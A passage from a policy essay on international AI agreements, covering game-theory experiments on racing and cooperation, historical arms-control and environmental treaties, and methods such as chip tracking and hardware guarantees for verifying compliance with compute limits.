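| Sometimes wrong, shared | 68 | 73% | 58% |
| Sometimes wrong, private | 72 | 61% | 46% |

Errors in the signals did not reduce cooperation. Over all rounds, players with shared but imperfect signals cooperated significantly more than players with accurate information, and players with private signals cooperated about as much as those with accurate information.

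The players achieved this by changing how they responded to apparent breaches. If two signals are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, every round of mutual cooperation has a 19 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If both players defected permanently after the first alarm, they would keep only 37 per cent of the gain from unbroken cooperation. Most cooperative players with imperfect signals instead did not retaliate after a single bad signal. Aoyagi and colleagues noted in the 2019 published version that such changes in strategy reduce the harm from errors. False alarms in an AI agreement might therefore be less damaging than they would be in a model with automatic retaliation.

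However, even the worst-informed players immediately received a signal that was correct nine times out of ten. Nobody had to uncover a secret programme that had been running for months, or pay for inspectors. The experiment is therefore better evidence about false alarms than about concealment. Other evidence on errors is mixed. Dal Bó and Fréchette also describe an earlier experiment, with 166 participants and a different kind of signal, in which cooperation fell as the signal became less accurate.

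Comparing shared and private signals is relevant to whether two governments need a joint inspectorate or could each rely on their own intelligence services. *Private Monitoring Revisited*, which tested several sets of payoffs, found that shared signals increased cooperation only when cooperating was costly relative to the benefit. Governments that care a lot about their lead would be in that position, because they give up more by holding back. A shared source of information may therefore help most where realists think an agreement is least likely to last.

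Few of these experiments allow anything like a negotiation. In one exception, players could propose and agree to a non-binding plan before each choice. Theorists had suspected that partners who could talk would excuse each other's breaches and so be unable to sustain the highest level of cooperation. The experimenters offered a middle level that should have been easier to sustain, but players rarely chose it, so the ability to renegotiate did not make them settle for a shallower agreement.

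### An AI race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had players act as rival technology companies. Of the 471 people they recruited through the online platform Prolific, 340 completed the experiment. In each round, each member of a pair chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choices. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

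The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A player who chose unsafe half the time faced half the maximum.

From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the two higher levels, a comparison they had preregistered. Players' general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

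The payoffs may explain why the extra risk made so little difference. Each round pays each player 1 point if both choose safe and 2 if both choose unsafe. If only one chooses unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose safe would average 59 points each, including half the prize. Two who always chose unsafe would average 61 points each at 10 per cent risk, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent.

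At the lowest risk, the pair had nothing to gain from agreeing to be safe. At the higher levels, mutual safety was worth much more, but a single unsafe move could win the whole prize from a rival who stayed safe throughout. In a nine-round race, such a move was worth about 103 points on average at 60 per cent risk and 99 at 90 per cent, so raising the maximum risk hardly changed the incentive to make it.

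Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group later, so the difference between 64 and 56 per cent is less reliable than it looks. South Africans made up 69 per cent of that group, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent group. When the regressions account for nationality and other characteristics, the effect of the risk level is no longer statistically clear.

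Fernández Domingos and Han also ran exploratory regressions. In one, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. Players who opened with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make others later. But in a second regression, which allowed some pairs to be more inclined to take risks than others, the link with the rival's last move was weaker and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

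The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker still. Players who were behind chose unsafe more often when both players had chosen safe in the previous round, but this result was significant only in some versions of the regression. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect of being behind was the opposite. In the regression that did not separate these cases, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe.

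Institutionalists can point to how players responded to a rival's conduct, since an agreement that stopped the first unsafe move might prevent several more. Realists can point out that more than half of choices were unsafe even though every move was visible. Transparency alone was not enough to make most choices safe when whoever was ahead took the whole prize. But the players neither had an agreement nor could propose one, so the experiment cannot show whether an agreement would have restrained them. The setback also harmed only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe might harm both sides.

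### Language models in place of people

Language models can play thousands of such games cheaply, and researchers could use them to rehearse negotiations that are hard to stage with people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same race and compared their choices with those of 340 people from the original experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han were co-authors.

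| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but it did not play like the people. The people's choices depended mainly on the rival's previous move, while no single factor predicted the model's choices well. Pham and colleagues sorted all the games into eleven patterns of play and found people in all eleven, but Claude Opus 5 in only two. A simulation with one model might therefore give consistent results and still miss most of the ways people would behave.

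Models can also misunderstand the game. In a test of 685 questions, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters and changing the story around the game altered its play by up to 34 percentage points, although the rules stayed the same. These failures do not explain the differences between the seven models in the table, because Qwen was not one of them and larger models may well do better.

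The models' choices also depended on how the players were described. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the instructions described the company's executive as highly willing to take risks, it chose the unsafe option more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Anyone simulating talks between Washington and Beijing would have to describe each leader, and those descriptions could determine the result. Pham and colleagues use the human data as a reference and do not treat the models as substitutes for people.

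### From participants to governments and boards

Students and online workers differ from presidents and chief executives in many ways, but personal traits may matter less than one would expect. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that risk aversion, economic training, altruism, intelligence or patience systematically affects cooperation in repeated games that can sustain it. Most players seem to cooperate because they expect to benefit in the long run, which is also how both accounts describe states. But only one or two studies examine some of these traits, and none of this research compares students with heads of government.

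Laboratory experiments probably differ from real negotiations more in the situation than in the people involved. Laboratory players know all four payoffs and know that their partner sees the same table. Governments have to estimate their payoffs, and officials within one government may disagree about whether a race is more dangerous than falling behind. An experiment can show how people respond to a prisoner's dilemma, but not whether the United States and China are in one. Higher stakes could make governments either more or less cooperative than players who might lose £2, because governments have far more to lose both from a catastrophe and from trusting the wrong rival.

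Company boards may be somewhat more like the experienced players, because AI firms compete through repeated model releases and learn how their rivals respond. But boards also answer to investors and regulators, who have no counterpart in a two-player game. In the "Racing to Ruin" model, a fairly small chance that the rival is reasonable can be enough for a firm to stop first. The laboratory results suggest more caution. With Gan's payoffs, full weight on the lead and a 90 per cent chance of another round, cooperation is worthwhile if a player thinks there is at least a 23 per cent chance that the other will cooperate until someone defects. Even so, the estimate is that fewer than 40 per cent of experienced players would try cooperating.

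In a tabletop exercise, participants act out a crisis between governments. Former officials know things about alliances, bureaucracies and the other side's habits that students don't. But they no longer have to answer for the outcome, and the organisers decide what happens if someone cheats. An exercise that ended in an agreement could show which terms experienced people found acceptable. To show that inspections had produced the agreement, the organisers would need to run the same crisis many times, with and without inspections.

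Survey experiments can reach enough people for that kind of comparison. For example, researchers could describe an AI treaty with inspections to half the respondents and one without them to the other half. The answers would be evidence about what Putnam called ratification, the consent that leaders need at home. They would be weaker evidence about compliance, because respondents give up nothing by approving of a treaty, while a government might have to keep it when its rival appeared to be pulling ahead.

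## What older treaties show

Governments choose which treaties to join, so researchers studying real agreements have to account for selection effects. They try to do this with statistics, and can then use individual cases to show why a treaty held or failed.

### Averages across many treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) is the broadest attempt to measure the effects of treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues went through 24,096 records, found 224 relevant studies, and pooled 199 estimates from 82 of those studies, covering 53 treaties. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall.

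The team also compared design features in the treaties outside trade and finance. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy brief on the same research, that only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. This is awkward for institutionalists who expect agreements to work mainly by providing information. It fits the repeated game better, because in that model discovery deters a cheater only if someone acts on it.

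These results do not measure how much treaties changed conduct. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and migration, the team converted them to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, so it rises when a study measures an effect more precisely, even if the effect is no larger. The "no measurable effect" category also includes treaties that researchers have studied too little or too poorly to tell whether they had an effect.

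Pooling studies does not remove the selection effect either, because each estimate has only the correction that the original study made. The bias can make treaties look either less or more effective than they are. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with worse human rights practices and more child labour among its members. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, expecting few consequences if they ignore them. If so, some of the apparent harm is due to which governments signed rather than to the treaty itself. The finding on enforcement may instead overstate the benefit, if governments accept sanctions only in treaties they expect to keep.

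The timing of the effects is also ambiguous. Studies found the largest effects when they measured from signature. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman reports much smaller effects when measured from ratification and none from entry into force. He takes this as evidence that treaties work by socialising governments during negotiations. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed once they had already decided to change course.

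The review covered only treaties with more than two parties, so it left out the arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. That is a large gap when considering an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The review did find weaker results for treaties negotiated in larger forums, which mildly favours a two-country deal.

### One rule, examined closely

A long debate over one monetary rule shows what correcting for selection involves. International Monetary Fund (IMF) members that accept Article VIII of its treaty promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the Fund rarely punishes breaches. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used the rule to test the realist objection that treaties only reflect what governments already want.

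In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, governments that had accepted the rule restricted payments in 26 per cent of years, compared with 76 per cent for the others. After allowing for measurable differences such as growth and reserves, Simmons still found that acceptance made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. She argued that markets enforced the rule, because investors and traders prefer predictable governments and a public legal promise makes a reversal more damaging to a government's reputation.

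von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data to argue that the rule mostly screened its members. The share of future members with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they signed. In those years they already behaved like countries that had signed. The IMF encouraged this, since it generally urged governments to accept the obligation only after they had removed most restrictions.

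Some of the traits that set such governments apart, like a real commitment to open markets, do not appear in any dataset. Von Stein therefore estimated jointly which countries sign and which restrict payments. If countries sign more readily and restrict less than their measurable traits predict, some hidden trait probably explains both. She found a strong link of this kind among members, with a correlation of −0.53. She then calculated how the average non-member would have behaved if it had signed but was otherwise unchanged. The largest effect was now about 13 points, and she concluded that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain governments.

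Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that most of the drop from 27 to 13 was unrelated to selection. Von Stein had also changed the statistical model, the treatment of time and the group of countries for which she calculated the effect. When they ran her model without the correction for hidden traits and then with it, the difference was modest.

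| Time since the country last restricted payments | Effect of signing, no correction (points) | Effect of signing, corrected (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 13.7 | 9.8 |
| Second year | 16.4 | 12.9 |
| Third year | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Eighth year | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The correction removes 28 per cent of the effect in the first year and 21 per cent in the second. The second-year figure is very uncertain, ranging from −3.5 to 28.5 points. From the third year on, the effect is close to zero in both columns, perhaps because a country that has kept payments open that long is unlikely to restrict them anyway.

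Simmons and Hopkins raised a more serious objection to von Stein's method. Von Stein's equation for who signs includes a variable marking the years after signing. By construction, that variable predicts membership perfectly, and a model of this type cannot give reliable estimates when it includes such a variable. Simmons and Hopkins instead matched members with similar non-members and found effects close to the original ones. But matching accounts only for measured traits, so it does not resolve von Stein's concern about unmeasured ones.

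Simmons and Hopkins disagree with von Stein about the years before signing, and their disagreement matters for AI. If governments removed restrictions because they were preparing to join, that change is part of the treaty's effect, and the usual estimates are too low. Von Stein doubted this because members became more likely to restrict payments again after the year they signed. Simmons and Hopkins also argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, so evidence of screening does not rule out a constraining effect. In their view, usually only governments that intend to comply will sign, but after signing they try harder to keep their word when it becomes inconvenient.

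### The spread of nuclear weapons

Matching has also produced the best-known estimate of a security treaty's effect, in Fuhrmann and Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which studied the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). All NPT members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six had linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven had found mixed results or no clear relationship, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a review of the paper by the Washington think tank CSIS.

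Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that had been about as likely to ratify. They put the yearly chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons at 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

The weak point is again something nobody can measure, in this case what each government wants. The data count as members a government that never wanted the bomb, one that gave up its plans under pressure from allies, and one whose new leaders regret their predecessors' signature. Governments that do want the bomb have good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical answer so far but suspects that statistics may never settle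 the question.

A realist could accept the whole estimate and still attribute the effect to power, since a reluctant government might join and comply partly because of pressure from allies or the threat of sanctions or force. According to *Durable institution under fire?*, the treaty achieved much of its success during the Cold War and the period of American dominance that followed, and the rise of China and Russia will now test it. Institutionalists can point out that, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, only North Korea has left the treaty in 50 years, and no country has built a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

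That record is partly due to luck and to people who were not inspectors. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that the original inspections concentrated on facilities that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite the inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group made Iran's secret programme public.

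### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspectors would sometimes have to visit a site because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. Each side also knew that inspectors who reduced this doubt might spy, a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman later modelled. The treaty signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

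An institutionalist would expect this result, because the agreement went only as far as each side could check from outside. A realist would reply that neither superpower gave up anything it needed. Both went on to test hundreds of weapons underground. France and China still wanted to test in the atmosphere, so they stayed out of the treaty and tested there for years.

Later events help to separate the two explanations. If the difficulty of monitoring had been the only obstacle to a full test ban, better monitoring should have removed it. A worldwide network of about 300 stations now detects the acoustic waves and particles from explosions, and Baker found no known major failure in its record. Governments concluded a comprehensive ban in 1996, but Baker judged in 2023 that it was not on track to enter into force. The five recognised nuclear powers had all stopped testing by 1996 anyway. The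 limits of monitoring seem to have determined how far the 1963 treaty could go, but better monitoring did not make governments willing to bind themselves completely.

### One ban with inspectors and one without

Two bans on whole classes of weapons come closer to a direct comparison. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal inspection process. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a standing organisation, the OPCW, which can send inspectors to any of its 193 members. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened under each. The Soviet Union joined the biological ban but secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Under the chemical ban, inspectors have overseen the destruction of all the stockpiles that members declared. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023.

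However, the comparison overstates the value of inspections, because the biological weapons ban, which lacks them, covers the technology for which they would have worked least well. Vaynman and Volpe, whom War on the Rocks cites, observe that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the plant around it may be full of commercial secrets. Talks on inspections for the ban failed partly for this reason, and partly over biodefence and export controls. Wasil and colleagues add that the United States rejected one proposed method because it was concerned about proprietary information.

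Realists can also explain compliance and violation without reference to inspections. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty banning them, so its later compliance is weak evidence that the treaty changed its behaviour. Chemical weapons were of limited use to states with nuclear weapons and modern air forces. The Soviet Union broke the biological ban because it valued the weapons, though institutionalists would add that the violation lasted so long because nobody could inspect its facilities.

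Syria is the more revealing case, since it wanted chemical weapons and was subject to inspection. It joined the convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, which fits the realist account, and gave up most of its declared stock. International investigators established that it later used chemical weapons again, and the other members suspended some of its rights in the organisation. Syria's ally Russia blocked stronger measures in the UN Security Council. The monitoring worked, but the response was too weak to change Syria's conduct. This matches the finding of Hoffman and colleagues that enforcement matters more than oversight. The case is also discouraging for AI, because the most likely violators would be great powers or firms under their protection.

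### Rivals who inspected each other

The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's most important weapons for decades. Under the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I in 1972, they relied on satellites and presumably spies. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the later START treaties, they also declared the numbers, types and locations of their weapons and let the other side's inspectors check. START I allowed inspectors to visit suspect sites at short notice and to stay permanently at certain facilities. Wasil and colleagues report that a joint commission settled disputes.

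Baker found no known major failure in these stronger systems. They detected the few known attempts at serious violations, such as the development of a banned type of missile. Breaches that nobody discovered would not appear in this record. Still, institutionalists can fairly say that hostile governments accepted inspection of their nuclear forces, which most people would have thought impossible in 1963.

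Realists can say that the two sides limited weapons they already had more than enough of. SALT I froze the number of launchers, which satellites could count, so both sides put more warheads on each missile. Similarly, the test ban moved testing underground. In both cases, the rivals followed the rule but kept competing in whatever it did not cover.

As relations with the United States collapsed, Russia stopped inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Its main stated reason was Western support for Ukraine, not any particular complaint about missiles. Institutionalists expect links between issues to hold agreements together, but in this case the link to the war in Ukraine ended the inspections.

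Both governments said they would stay within the treaty's numerical limits. The limits may have restrained them even without inspections, or neither may have wanted more weapons at the time. The lack of inspections also made it harder to confirm that they were complying, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles had ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile and failing to persuade it to comply. The two enemies were evidently able to inspect each other, but the inspections stopped when what they wanted from each other changed.

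### The ozone treaty and its largest producer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty that worked. It first required members to halve their production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. Countries have since eliminated about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Few treaties have required so large a change and achieved it. The protocol's success shows that environmental treaties vary widely in their results, even though their average record is poor.

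The Montreal Protocol penalised countries outside it without needing a court. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later products that contained them. Each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, which made staying out more expensive. From 1990, a fund also paid developing countries' extra costs of complying. China and India joined after members agreed to create the fund.

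A realist would argue that the treaty recorded what the strongest state and the largest producer already wanted. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 and wanted other countries to accept similar costs. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, was better placed than most of its rivals to sell substitutes.

The history of DuPont's research suggests otherwise. The company largely stopped work on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation began to look unlikely. The substitutes would cost more, so hardly anyone would buy them while CFCs remained legal. DuPont resumed the work in 1986, when international limits looked likely, and came out in favour of limits the same year. The expected rules had therefore partly created its interest in the treaty. The threat of American regulation and the scientific evidence also pushed DuPont towards accepting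 limits. It had refused to end CFC production, but agreed to do so weeks later, in March 1988, after a panel of scientists reported stronger evidence of ozone loss.

The Montreal Protocol is the best of the five cases for institutionalists, because it changed what a powerful firm found profitable. Its monitoring was also unusually good, because CFCs spread around the world and scientists could detect a breach without entering a factory. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again within about two years.

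### What carries over to AI

Speed is the most obvious difference. American and Soviet negotiators took from 1982 to 1991 to agree START I. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about 260,000-fold in those nine years, and any limit the negotiators had started with would be meaningless. The Montreal Protocol is a better model because its members could tighten the agreed cuts as evidence came in, without ratifying a new treaty each time.

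Rivals would probably adapt to an AI agreement as they did to the test ban and SALT I. A limit on compute would encourage firms to get more out of each chip, and more efficient algorithms change how much capability a given amount of compute can produce, according to War on the Rocks. A firm could then comply and still build a system the parties had meant to prevent. The parties would need to revise the agreement's thresholds often or limit capabilities directly, and capabilities are harder to count than launchers.

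Governments owned the missiles in START, but private companies own most frontier AI. The chemical and ozone treaties are closer, since they regulated private industry. But DuPont could switch to another product, while a laboratory that pauses has no obvious replacement to sell unless rules make customers prefer systems with better evidence of safety. Markets would also not necessarily enforce an AI promise as Simmons thinks they enforced the monetary one. Traders gain when a government keeps payments open, whereas investors in an AI company might gain if it secretly pulled ahead.

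Frontier AI falls between missiles and biological weapons in how easily compliance can be verified, according to War on the Rocks. Finding a large data centre is like counting missile silos, but learning what happens inside it is more like inspecting a vaccine plant. Frontier AI also leaves no equivalent of the traces that nuclear tests and CFCs leave in the air.

Trade measures might be easier to copy, since few countries can make advanced chips. Members could refuse to sell these chips to countries that stayed outside the agreement. But for the threat to work as it did under the Montreal Protocol, joining would have to restore access. The United States already restricts chip sales to China because of their rivalry. If those restrictions stayed in place even if China joined, they would give it no reason to join.

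An AI agreement would be easier to reach with few parties, and at least at first the United States and China could settle the main terms between them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for strategic arms. A treaty under which those two kept the most advanced systems and all other countries agreed to abstain would be more like the NPT, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate would then be relevant. The estimate is much weaker evidence on whether the United States and China would restrain each other, because it describes countries that stronger states could pressure or punish, and no state could do that to both of them.

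## Whether compliance on AI could be checked

In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of discovery in time is enough to deter a breach. Whether inspectors could achieve that chance of discovery depends on what they have to find. A data centre with 100,000 chips is a large industrial site, so it would be easier to find than a better training method, which may be a short piece of code.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed verification methods for a hard case, in which the United States and China distrust each other and either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They think governments could probably check many agreements, even at short notice, although most of the methods need years of research first. Physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. For example, inspectors could count the chips in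 a data centre long before the chips can report on themselves. Scher has since co-written a draft treaty to halt work on superintelligence, so he has reason to hope that verification is possible.

### Finding the chips

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), enforcing a limit on training would require inspectors to track new chips, find existing ones, and check how owners use them. Tracking new chips is the easiest of these tasks. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and if that failed, governments could halt production. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold, but would become much harder if production spread to more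 places.

For existing chips, each government would begin by declaring its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would then count a sample, check identifiers and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think a registry and counts are feasible within a year. A rival would learn from these where a country's compute is, but not much about how the country uses it.

A chip count confirms only what a government has declared. The research group Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but it located the buildings housing only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 chips over four to six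 months. A single owner is unlikely to hold all the missing chips, but one that did could carry out several such training runs.

Satellites can find large undeclared sites without anyone's permission, but they show only what is visible from outside. In one test, a computer program recognised every known data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records also show sites of that size, but factories and cryptocurrency mines can use as much power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use.

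Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government were actively hiding it, though one near the upper end would be difficult to hide. Their lower limit of 10,000 chips is based on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

Whether this is good enough depends on the rule. Four of the eight proposals compared set a fixed limit on the compute for a training run, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long an undeclared site would take to reach three of these limits, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed.

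| Limit on a training run | Site with 10,000 chips | Site with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 9.5 months |

A site about as small as satellites can detect would exceed the strictest compute limit in days, but would need years to exceed the loosest. Inspectors enforcing a low limit would therefore need to know about almost every chip. A high limit is easier to check, but more efficient algorithms would undermine it.

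### Seeing what known chips do

A data-centre operator could keep a record of every job its chips ran. Inspectors would rerun part of a recorded job at a second data centre and compare the results. If the confirmed jobs accounted for nearly all the chips' working hours, too few hours would remain for a forbidden run.

Secrecy makes this difficult, because rerunning a job requires access to its code. Scher and Thiergart compare such information to the location of nuclear weapons in its sensitivity. The second data centre could in principle report only whether the results matched, but both governments would have to trust it not to leak anything else.

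Measuring a chip's power use and data traffic from outside would reveal less. Ansari reports that programs using such measurements have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but in settings where nobody was trying to mislead them. Even with honest users, if a country's data centres ran 10,000 permitted jobs a month and a program wrongly flagged 5 per cent of them, inspectors would have 500 false alarms to investigate.

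Another option is to restrict how chips communicate. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, while running a finished model, known as inference, requires much less communication. Inspectors could confirm that an operator had divided its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if governments need verification soon, because it uses existing equipment and requires no access to code. But it might also prevent permitted work with images or video, and it could become ineffective if developers change how they train models.

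### Insiders and inspectors

Whistleblowers can reveal activity that no sensor would detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts them first in its list of methods for finding secret projects. Governments could copy the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Such a programme could start now, and it would expose few legitimate secrets. But nobody has estimated how likely an AI whistleblower is to come forward, or how soon. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests regular interviews with staff, so that inspectors would not have to wait for a volunteer.

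In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety propose that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading laboratories. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of chip use, question employees and examine equipment. This would be more intrusive than the embedded evaluators that Fudenberg and Koh recommend to firms, because the inspectors would answer to a rival government.

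Choussat and Khoja argue that inspectors with this much access could check detailed rules, including limits on AI systems that do research autonomously, without new technology. They accept that inspectors would learn trade secrets, but reply that states can already steal many of them through hacking and bribery. This reply is only partly convincing, because a government that loses some secrets to spies may still refuse to hand over the rest, especially if the laboratory also works for its military. Inspectors would also need chip tracking to help them find laboratories they don't already know about.

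### Chips that report or refuse

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are meant to provide the same information with less exposure. A small "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and checks what the chip does. It could certify that the chip had followed a rule without revealing the chip's other work, or block a forbidden job.

The United States and China would have to trust the processor itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, suggest that the two countries could design it together or each supply their own. With two processors, every output would pass through both, and the device would lock if their results differed. Neither country could then use a hidden flaw in its own processor undetected, though both would still have to trust the enclosure.

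Inspectors would also test finished devices for sabotage. Aarne and Petrie calculate that inspectors who examined one device in every 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. By the same formula, the chance is over 99 per cent if 5,000 devices are compromised, but only about 10 per cent if 100 are. Sampling is therefore useful against a large secret training run, which needs many chips, but offers little protection against the theft of a model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

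Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements in which chips only verify conduct from those in which they also enforce rules, and argue that comprehensive agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions. Enforcement makes defection less tempting. A government that decides to cheat or withdraw can start training at once if the chips only verify conduct, but if they also enforce the rules, it must first defeat the restrictions or obtain other chips, which gives its rival time to respond.

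Gan's example illustrates what that delay might be worth. In month 24 of the pause, when the response window is 5.74 months, the pause is worth 0.70, less than the 1.0 from racing. If enforcement added six months, and monitors could detect an attempt to defeat it as easily as a secret training run, they would have 11.74 months to find the breach. The necessary monitoring would then cost about half as much, and the pause would be worth 1.62.

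Chips that enforce an agreement's rules may make compliance easier but also deter states from joining. Aarne and Petrie warn that a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. A realist would expect neither great power to accept that risk.

Such chips are also years away. Ansari cites estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop these mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely. If they began now, they would finish between 2032 and 2034, in time for the pause that Plan A schedules for 2035. Scher and Thiergart think a separate processor could be ready sooner, after one or two years of development and another year to manufacture it and fit it to existing chips, although someone would have to find those chips first.

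### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause". Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. People could keep using existing models, and governments would gradually retire the older chips. Three of the researchers write in Mint that a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

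One way to make such a chip is to build a single approved model into it. *Hardwired*, by aicentral, describes an example from the Toronto company Taalas, which put Meta's Llama 3.1 8B into silicon. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for each user. This shows the idea can work for a small model, but frontier models are far larger. Companies also replace them often, which makes building one into a chip unattractive today, though a pause would remove much of that problem.

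The proposal could reverse the trend in Gan's model, because a cheater would need longer each year to catch up as the stock of chips that can train new models fell. Inspectors could also focus on how chips are designed and made, and would need to know less about the jobs that data centres run.

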